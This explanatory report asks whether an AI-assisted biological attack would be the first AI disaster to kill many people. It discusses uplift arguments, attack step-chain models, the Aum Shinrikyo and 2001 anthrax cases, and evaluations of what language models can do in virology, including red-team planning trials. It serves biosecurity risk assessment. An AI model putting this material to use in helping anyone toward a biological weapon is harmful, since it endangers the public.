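# Would a biological attack be the first AI disaster to kill many people?

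## The claim and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now answer detailed questions about biology, help to plan laboratory work and propose new proteins. Two kinds of system do most of this work. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general systems that learn from text. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or propose new sequences. Both have uses in medicine, but governments and AI companies fear that somebody will use them to make a weapon. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes a declaration in which 29 countries said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This fear has led to a more specific prediction, that the first AI disaster to kill many people will be biological.

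The prediction is true only if four conditions hold: AI made a difference, many people died, the cause was biological, and no other AI disaster on that scale came earlier. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. COVID-19 was biological and killed millions, but AI did not cause it. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States were also biological, but they killed five people and infected 17 others, long before today's AI existed.

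An AI-assisted attack or accident is one that AI made possible, more likely or more severe. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a poison and then does what he would have done anyway doesn't meet that definition. The usual measure of AI's contribution is uplift, which is how much better a person does with AI than a similar person does with only the internet and other ordinary sources. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon, and concluded that AI mainly makes steps on existing routes easier. If that is still right, an AI-assisted attack would look much like an unassisted one. It would then be hard to tell whether AI mattered, because that depends on a judgement about what the attacker could have done without it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues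 (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, ask what a biological weapon designed with AI help would look like and how anyone could estimate the losses from it in advance.

This report uses "many people" to mean at least 100 deaths in a single event, and calls such an event a "mass-casualty event". That threshold is low for this literature. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for threats that could do more than $10 billion or $100 billion of damage. The choice affects the answer because a threshold of 100 deaths allows chemical attacks and attacks with agents that do not spread to count, while a threshold of a million deaths would nearly always exclude them.

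The word "first" makes the prediction a comparison with every other way AI might kill many people. Chin mentions autonomous weapons as another possible source of mass casualties. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-assisted biological disasters had a 0.2% chance each year and all other AI disasters together had a 0.1% chance. A biological disaster would then come first about two times in three, although the chance of either kind of disaster within ten years would be only about 3%. So a forecaster can give a low probability of any disaster in the near term and still believe that a biological one is the most likely to come first.

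### Agents that spread and agents that do not

The World Health Organization and the United Nations define a biological weapon as a means of deliberately harming people, animals or plants with biological substances, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Fakti. It usually consists of an agent and a way to deliver it. The agent may be a pathogen (a bacterium, virus or fungus that causes disease) or a toxin (a poison that a living organism makes).

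For the number of deaths, the important difference is whether the agent passes from one person to another.

| Kind of agent | Example | Passes between people? | What limits the number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | Smallpox | Yes | Immunity, treatment, changes in behaviour, public-health measures |
| Non-contagious pathogen | Anthrax | No, for practical purposes | How many people the release reaches |
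| Toxin | Botulinum toxin | No | How many people the release reaches |

A release of anthrax or botulinum toxin that reaches 500 people can harm at most those 500, but a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the people first exposed. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or keep away from each other, and an outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

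The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy distinguishes transmissibility, how easily a pathogen spreads, from virulence, how much it harms its host. It describes COVID-19 as highly transmissible but not very virulent. Yet CTC Sentinel (2022), the centre's journal, cites World Health Organization estimates that link around 15 million deaths to the pandemic, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. That death toll is why people who worry about AI and biology mostly have contagious pathogens in mind, although none of the best-known attacks by individuals or small groups used one successfully.

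Like toxins, chemical weapons such as the nerve agent sarin poison people and do not spread by infection. They often act within seconds or minutes, while a disease may take days or weeks to cause symptoms.

### The argument from skill and motive

The main argument for expecting an AI-assisted biological attack does not depend on AI inventing anything. It says that the people able to make such weapons and the people who want to use them have rarely been the same people, and that AI could give the second group the skill of the first. Karnofsky, who wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives it in roughly these steps:

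1. A person with the right expertise and experience could make and use certain chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get.
2. Such an expert might also be able to coach a relative novice from a distance, by answering questions and looking at pictures and video.
3. Few people have the expertise, and very few of those want to use it in this way.
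4. A future AI model could fill the expert's role as adviser, for anyone with access to the model.

A capable and widely available model would therefore greatly increase the number of people able to carry out such an attack. Karnofsky imagines somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, he distinguishes this from the danger that AI might help a government's weapons programme build something worse than it otherwise could. The argument from skill and motive is about more people being able to make basic weapons.

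Some of the premises are more secure than others. It is easy to accept that few people have the skill. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people, or roughly one in 270,000, could assemble an influenza virus from a public genome sequence, and he notes that others might put the number lower. (He thinks the share is probably higher for chemical weapons.) He acknowledges that experts dispute whether an expert could make a biological weapon cheaply. Coaching from a distance was still being tested when he wrote in 2024. One obstacle to it is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A novice, somebody with little or no laboratory experience, may follow correct written advice and still fail in a wet lab, where people work physically with cells, microbes or chemicals.

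Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a fuller version in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the ability and the motive to release a plague may even be negatively correlated, because somebody with the ability is probably highly educated, disciplined and in a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. He names some exceptions but thinks they are rare. He fears that AI will break the correlation by giving a disturbed loner the ability of a virologist with a doctorate. He imagines AI guiding that person for weeks or months and catching mistakes along the way, much as technical support helps somebody who is bad with computers, rather than just reciting a fact.

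Many terrorists have been well educated, which seems to contradict the negative correlation. Amodei answers that this is what we should expect if attacks are hard, because only able people would then succeed, whatever the wider population of would-be killers looks like. His answer is logically sound, but it also means that we can learn little from past attackers about how many unskilled people would choose biology if they could.

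Much of the disagreement is about this point. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, but attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the magazine that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon. This is good evidence that skill alone does not produce attackers, but weaker evidence against Amodei, who agrees that skilled people seldom want to attack and worries about people without those skills.

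Amodei says the best objection is that violent people might not choose a biological attack. It could infect the attacker, it does not fit the military-style fantasies that many of them have, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it would take months of patience. He finds this "very flimsy protection", because motives change, organised terrorists do put in long effort, and a rare motive has to appear only once. Still, he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. His claim is about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

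An older version of the argument concerned synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms. Some twenty years ago, writers on the subject predicted that amateurs would soon be able to create new organisms in a garage, and security experts concluded that terrorists would be able to as well. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists that link between amateur biology and terrorism among the field's "myths". The precedent is a reason for caution about inferring attacks from easier access to tools. It doesn't refute the AI version, because an AI could also explain why an experiment had failed, which cheaper kits could not do.

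Both of the main statements come from people with ties to Anthropic. Amodei runs the company, and Karnofsky discloses that he is married to its president and has financial exposure through his spouse to both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to want outsiders to test the argument, though they don't make it wrong. Both men also say that the danger depends on defences outside AI, such as checks on who can order synthetic DNA.

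### An attack as a chain of steps

Someone with an adviser is still far from killing anyone, because analysts usually describe an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. Broadly, the attacker must form the intent and keep it, plan, acquire what the plan requires, produce the agent and release it. Different papers divide these steps differently. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), about a biological design tool for proteins, uses seven. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* marks the transition from planning to physical work, a natural point to ask whether advice from an LLM is still enough.

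Small improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. At 70% per step, it is about 17%, more than five times as high. Raising each step from 50% to about 57% is enough to double the overall chance. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested LLMs were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But a single hard step can keep the overall chance low. If four steps each have a 70% chance but AI cannot help with the fifth, which stays at 5%, the overall chance is about 1%.

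In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a mathematical model of such a chain to work out who the most likely attacker would be. They assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, and that an actor's chance at each step rises with its power. In their model, the attacker is likely to be a powerful actor when the chain is long, because almost all the weak ones fail at some step. When fewer steps are necessary, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. AI that makes a step nearly certain has the same effect as removing it. With two of the five steps gone and a 50% chance at each of the rest, the overall chance of success is 12.5%. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3 could ease four of its seven steps, though easing a step may fall well short of removing it.

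Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give a badly wrong answer. One reason is that the same people carry out all the steps. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%. But the competent groups complete all five steps 59% of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall success rate is about 30%, compared with about 3% if the steps were independent.

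Another reason is that steps vary in how well they go, as well as in whether they succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes this point about computer attacks, where the quality of preparation changes the odds of every later step. The same applies to a biological attack. A step may also have several possible routes. Two independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one works, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that giving such a step a single small probability understates the risk. Dependence between steps can also lower the odds, for instance when a failed early attempt alerts the police.

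The remedy in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is to estimate the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives an exact result in theory, but nobody has good data for them. The paper calculates yearly risk as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. With one serious attempt every ten years, an invented figure, the 3% chain would produce a successful attack about once in 320 years and the 17% chain about once in 60. AI could also change the number of attempts, if people try things they would once have thought hopeless, and a test of laboratory skill would not measure that.

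### Other routes to the first disaster

The argument from skill and motive suggests that the first AI disaster to kill many people would be the deliberate release of a contagious pathogen by people who could not have managed it alone. But other events could come first. A small attack with a toxin or a non-contagious pathogen is easier to carry out, so it could be the first AI-assisted biological attack but kill far fewer than 100 people. A chemical attack could kill more than 100 people first, which would refute the prediction because the cause would not be biological. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, and according to Transformer it could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands, if the cult behind it had carried out its original plan. Cyberattacks that use AI are already common, but Amodei considers them much less likely to kill people.

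*Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, separates biosafety risks (unintended release or exposure) from biosecurity risks (deliberate harm). If AI speeds up research on dangerous pathogens and one of them accidentally escapes from a laboratory, the event could satisfy all four parts of the prediction even though nobody intended harm. Safeguards that look for malicious users would not detect this risk, because no malicious user would be involved.

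## Past attacks and how rarely they are tried

As far as anyone knows, nobody outside a government has killed 100 people with a biological weapon in the past 50 years. Few have tried, and most who hoped to kill many people never had anything dangerous to release. Their cases are the best evidence of what stopped them, and therefore of how much an AI adviser might have helped.

### The main cases

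In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, carried out the biological attack that made the most people ill. They contaminated food with salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks*, a review from emergency medicine, lists restaurants and grocery stores among the targets. Several hundred people fell ill and nobody died. As Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek explain in *Going Viral* (2022), the cult wanted to keep people from voting in a local election. It was not attempting mass murder, so a common microbe that made people sick for a few days was enough.

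Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to bring about the end of the world. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes how its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert, then came to believe it was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally decided to hasten it. That decision seems to have followed a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Much of what outsiders know about its biological programme comes from interviews with senior members, some on death row, which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) drew on in *Aum Shinrikyo*.

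The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and then anthrax. In 1990 it sprayed what it had made near Japan's parliament, an airport and two US naval bases, and in 1993 it sprayed again in Tokyo. Neither campaign seems to have harmed anyone. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness. According to Bleek, Asahara came to believe that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked.

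Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, says the cult failed because it never had a strain of anthrax that causes disease and its staff were not competent. The head of the biological work had studied virology, not bacteria. Bleek agrees that the lack of a harmful strain is the most likely reason, but thinks other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had found one. He blames the cult's incompetence as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that another group might be more capable. Leitenberg, a long-standing critic of official warnings about bioterrorism, considers the threat very low.

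Aum had more success with chemical weapons. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) counts three deliberate releases of the nerve agent sarin within a year. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. That June the cult killed seven people in Matsumoto. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. Later counts give 14 deaths because one victim died years afterwards.

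The same leader, with the same money and followers, killed people with a chemical weapon after failing with biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave one reason when he presented his team's research. He said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

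Al-Qaeda made less progress than Aum. Leitenberg calls its anthrax work in Afghanistan before the end of 2001 a "mildly serious effort". The group paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to buy equipment and find a dangerous strain, but he failed. The man in charge of the work, who had a bachelor's degree and had run blood and urine tests in the Malaysian army, also achieved nothing. Leitenberg dismisses reports of al-Qaeda biological plots in Europe as spurious or trivial.

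The attacker who did kill people with anthrax was probably an expert. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to members of the US Congress and to news organisations. Investigators came to suspect Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a leading US biodefence laboratory. Five of the 22 people infected died. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* adds that 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and that decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. Ackerman and colleagues think the attacker aimed at least partly to spread fear and disruption. If so, we can't infer from the low death toll how many people he could have killed if he had tried to kill as many as possible.

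### Counting the attempts

Counts of biological attacks vary widely. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) uses the Global Terrorism Database. Ackerman and colleagues used it too, along with a second database that includes plots. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a third, which also includes threats. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes its figures from a 2015 analysis of the risks of research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

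| Count | Period | What it includes | Biological events | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bioterrorism* | 1970–2019 | Attacks in the Global Terrorism Database | 33 | 9 |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 1970–2019 | Attacks and attempted attacks in the same database | 38 | Not given |
| Ackerman and colleagues | Up to 2017 | Also plots and attempts to acquire an agent | 107 | Not given |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Attacks, plots and threats with an ideological motive | 123 | 19 |
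| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1972–2014 | Bioterrorism incidents | 42 | 5 |

These totals come to between one event every 18 months and four a year. Most of the events were minor, and some were only hoaxes or threats. Of the 123 events that Tin and colleagues found, 51 involved ricin, a plant toxin, and another 31 involved anthrax or botulinum toxin. Most of the perpetrators whose agent is known therefore chose one that does not spread from person to person. The database classifies each event by the agent the perpetrator intended to use, and some perpetrators never obtained it. In a later edition of the database, Righetti found that only 26 of 130 attempts to acquire a biological agent had succeeded.

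The counts also miss attempts. Tin and colleagues relied on public sources, which cover some countries much better than others, and their database leaves out crimes without an ideological motive. American police forces have no general duty to report extremist plots they foil. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century. But some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year there really intend to use ricin, which would be over 30 times the rate of public incidents.

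Aum shows that a large programme can go undetected. The police didn't notice its releases in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. If the cult had given up in 1993, we might never have heard of its biological programme.

This doesn't mean that many other such programmes existed. Leitenberg recalls that about ten years before he wrote, two US officials told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. The officials gave no evidence, and no such group had become publicly known by 2018.

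The Global Terrorism Database contains more than 200,000 events from 1970 to 2019. About one in 5,000 was biological, and most of the rest involved bombs or guns. Conventional attacks often fail too. By Righetti's count, only 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States killed anyone. But conventional attacks are so numerous, and the worst are so deadly, that they have killed far more people than the biological attacks in the database, which killed nine people in 50 years.

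### Why so few people try

Most people don't want to commit terrorism, and even among terrorists, few want to kill as many people as possible. A group with a political cause usually has supporters to protect, and a contagious disease could kill those supporters too. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both directed their scientists towards non-contagious weapons. Ackerman and colleagues think COVID-19 probably put most terrorist groups off contagious agents, because it showed how little control an attacker would have over the spread.

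They make an exception for apocalyptic cults, some extreme environmentalists and the part of the far right that wants to speed up society's collapse. RISE, a small group in Chicago in the 1970s, sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. Lone attackers may also have fewer friends and allies to worry about, but many have a personal grudge or a delusion rather than a plan for the world, and they tend to poison particular people.

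AI probably can't do much to make people want to commit mass murder. But it could affect which of those who want to will try, because people are more likely to start if they expect to succeed in three months than if they expect to fail after a year. Righetti makes this point about experts, who may try more often partly because they have a better chance of succeeding.

People also turn from biology to simpler weapons. Aum switched to sarin, and most terrorists never consider anything beyond explosives, firearms, knives or vehicles. Righetti estimates that about a third of people who spend a month trying to make a virus as a weapon would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. He bases this on how long past attackers spent on their plots and on a survey of experts and forecasters, who expected people to give up even sooner. Because most novices would give up within three to six months,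 an AI adviser would have to save them a lot of time to make much difference. It might also help with simpler weapons, in which case biology could remain the harder choice.

Of the explanations for why biological attacks are rare, a lack of skill is the one AI could change most. Leitenberg says that an attacker needs a pathogen and people competent to work with it, and that Aum and al-Qaeda had neither. A good adviser might have told Aum years earlier that its product was harmless, but would not have given the cult a pathogen or the feel for laboratory work that Danzig described. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think AI help with planning will probably increase both the number of terrorist attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure that it will make attacks deadlier, because physical obstacles remain.

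Some failures and arrests never become public, so attempts look rarer than they are. If many attempts are hidden, each one is less likely to succeed than the records suggest, but there are also more people whom better advice could help. AI might keep more plots hidden by replacing accomplices, since plotters would have fewer people to confide in. Righetti cites one study in which 26% of lone attackers revealed specific plans, and another in which 76% revealed something. However, the company that runs the AI may be able to read a plotter's conversations with it.

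### The base rate

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, which forecasters use as a starting point. Here the event is a biological attack by a person or group outside a government that kills at least 100 people, and the count for the past 50 years is zero. (State programmes are a separate matter. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of people in the 1970s.)

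Suppose the chance of such an attack is the same every year, *p*. The chance of 50 years without one is then (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If *p* were 6%, that chance would be only about 4.5%, so 50 years without an attack would be surprising. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which says that after *n* years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is about 3/*n*, or 6% for 50 years.

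Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of an upper bound. It adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without, which makes the estimate 1/52, or about 1.9% a year. The rule assumes that every value of *p* from 0% to 100% was equally likely before we looked at the record. That is unrealistic for mass-casualty bioterrorism, so 1.9% is probably too high as a best guess.

The next table shows how well different yearly chances fit the record, and what each would mean if it stayed the same.

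| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 50 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% |
| 1% | 61% | 10% |
| 2% | 36% | 18% |
| 6% | 4.5% | 46% |

Fifty years without a biological attack that kills many people is only about 1.6 times as likely if the yearly chance is 0.1% as if it is 1%. The record should therefore barely change the view of someone undecided between the two. It is good evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, but it doesn't show whether the risk is negligible or serious.

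Counting attempts instead of years doesn't solve the problem. None of the 107 incidents in the second database that Ackerman and colleagues used killed 100 people, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of an incident killing that many is about 3%. But most of those perpetrators weren't trying to kill that many, and some never got past plotting. Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make and release anthrax or any other airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the 2001 letters. Neither caused mass casualties, but with only two attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 78%. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the odds from the attempts that matter most.

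All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. For nearly all of those 50 years, no attacker had an AI adviser, so even a perfect estimate of the old rate would not be enough to estimate the new one. The same problem arises with other new kinds of attack. A base rate from earlier decades would have been little help in predicting the attacks of 11 September 2001, and al-Qaeda's leaders were themselves sceptical of the plan at first because of its scale and complexity.

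Experts' warnings also have a poor record. Leitenberg recalls that after 2001 several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. He thinks they were wrong and that the fear of those years reinforced itself. Their failure is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of an imminent attack, but a weaker reason to think the yearly risk is negligible. Even if the chance were 2% each year, ten years would most likely pass without an attack.

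### Whether a few attackers are enough

Sceptics say that too few people want to start an epidemic for AI to make much difference. Amodei replies that if enough malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them will do it. To choose between these views, we need to know how many such people there are and how often they would succeed.

Righetti, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, has tried to estimate how many people attempt such attacks. He counts anyone who, alone or in a group of up to five, spends at least a month in a given year working on making a virus as a weapon. He compared recorded plots with other rare kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. His central estimates are 0.3 people per million each year among biologists with a laboratory doctorate, 0.03 per million among people with a bachelor's degree in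 science or engineering, and 0.01 per million among others. Even the rate for biologists is roughly 200 times lower than the US homicide rate.

He estimates that about 150,000, 20 million and 200 million people worldwide in these three groups could afford the equipment. If his rates hold across each whole group, two or three people a year would make a serious start. That seems high compared with the public record, in which he counts only about two plotters with science degrees in some 30 years who might have used an epidemic agent if they could. Either most attempts stay hidden or his rates are too high for people who have little hope of success.

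Nearly all of these people would fail. In his baseline, the chance that anyone in the world makes and releases such a virus is about 1% a year (range 0.1% to 8%). Biologists with doctorates account for most of that chance, although they are by far the smallest group. This fits the 2001 letters, where the main suspect was an expert.

He then imagines an AI that coaches novices through the laboratory work and the planning. The number of people able to carry out the whole project rises from about 89,000 to about 981,000. Multiplying his central figures gives a release about once in 15 years, compared with once in a century in the baseline. The chance of a release rises by a smaller factor than the number of able people because most newcomers belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to try. Many releases would still fail to start an epidemic.

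The objection that attackers are too few is therefore fairly strong as long as nearly all of them fail, but it weakens as their chances improve. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, one attempt a year gives a 1% yearly chance of a successful attack. If one in five succeeds, one attempt every 20 years gives the same chance. Amodei is right that a rare motive gives no lasting protection once the means are easy, but "sooner or later" could mean a decade or a century.

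The number of motivated people is also the hardest part of the calculation to check. When Righetti surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions), their estimates for people with science degrees ran from 0.01 to 100 per million each year. He gave those answers less weight than the historical comparisons because he thought some were unreasonably high. Tests of AI models can't narrow that range, since they measure what people could do with help, not what they want to do. Righetti thinks governments, which may know about plots that never became public, have a better chance of narrowing it.

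## Tests of what AI models can do in biology

Righetti's higher estimate assumes an AI that can coach a novice through the whole project. Most of the evidence about whether such an AI exists comes from tests that involve no lab work. Question sets measure whether a model can answer hard questions about biology. Attack-planning studies measure whether people write better plans with a model than without one. Tests of biological design tools measure whether the DNA or protein sequences a tool proposes are likely to work.

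### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, included questions about methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons but left out openly hazardous material. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

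Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for scientific work. Later models have scored higher.

| Who took the test | Released or tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
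| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The scores for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from an online tracker, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. SecureBio tested the two newest OpenAI models itself and published the later result in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, an outside reader's notes on the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Different testers use different set-ups, so a gap of two or three points means little. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both beat every human expert who had taken the test.

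The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get all six right only about 23% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time will get all six about 53% of the time. If real questions behave roughly like this, the newest models misjudge about half as many statements as the experts do, which is a big difference but less dramatic than the scores suggest.

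Models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no company can watch for suspicious conversations, now do about as well. Reflection AI, which develops such "open-weight" models, compared 13 of them in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), using the 107 questions without images from a revised version of the test. The best model scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts on the same questions.

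We will learn less and less from further increases in these scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models already had close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in biology, though not on the VCT. SecureBio has since written harder questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on these, and Reflection AI notes that 14% is enough to beat the average biologist with a doctorate. Lack of book knowledge no longer seems to limit a good model as an adviser, but a test that only the model takes can't show whether a novice can use that knowledge.

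### Novices with a model to help them

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how much AI models help novices with biology tasks. The researchers gave novices eight sets of problems, including the VCT. Some novices could use several leading models from mid-2025, while others could use only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

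The headline result is that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the ratio of their scores. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was just over 17% with LLMs and about 5% without, a ratio of roughly three and a half.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with LLMs | Experts |
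|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | Not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was the molecular biology test, which covers routine laboratory methods. On that test, an LLM working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with LLMs. LLMs alone also outscored novices with LLMs on most of the other tests. Novices often failed to get the models' best answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

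The novices were also overconfident. When those with LLMs said they were 100% confident, they were correct only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without LLMs. A wrong answer has no consequences in a study, but somebody who acts on one in a laboratory may lose weeks before finding out.

LLMs showed no benefit on one task, a long virology design problem. Novices with LLMs scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everybody received the key scientific paper in advance, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, some of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source quickly. That could still help an attacker, but it would matter less to somebody who already knew the literature. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers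 accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

Only ten people, none with a science background, did most of the written tests. They alternated between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer tasks. The study is good evidence that LLMs help beginners answer difficult questions, but the size of the effect could be quite different among people who chose to attempt an attack. Most of the people who took the written tests were staff on hourly pay with no reward for good answers, and a determined person might search harder with or without an LLM.

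The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that novices with an LLM were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult piece of virology. It also found that models had overtaken biologists with doctorates at answering troubleshooting questions.

### Planning an attack

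Someone planning a biological attack needs correct answers, but also has to choose among many options, fit the steps together and notice when one of them is unrealistic. The earliest studies suggested that LLMs helped little with such planning.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to act as attackers and plan a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had one of two LLMs. Experts graded the plans. Teams with one LLM scored slightly higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans had serious flaws with or without AI. The teams used ordinary versions of the models, which refused some of their requests.

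OpenAI ran a similar trial the same year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both trials had so few people in each group that they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In December 2025 RAND published a paper that seems to contradict its earlier one. For *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long conversations with three models from 2024 about the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. They judged the models' instructions accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

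The two RAND studies measured different things. The 2024 study compared people with and without AI and graded their complete plans. Brent and McKelvey's 2025 paper used newer models and examined whether a model could describe one technical part of the work correctly. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much better off its imagined user would be than somebody with textbooks and a search engine. A team could still write a bad plan using an LLM that explains a procedure accurately. The 2024 result may also be out of date, and it provides little evidence about current models.

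Anthropic's more recent trials show larger gains. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons, so these trials measured how much AI helped people who were already skilled. In a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the average score rose from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with the model, out of 1, according to *Section 2*. Plans by people who used the model still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

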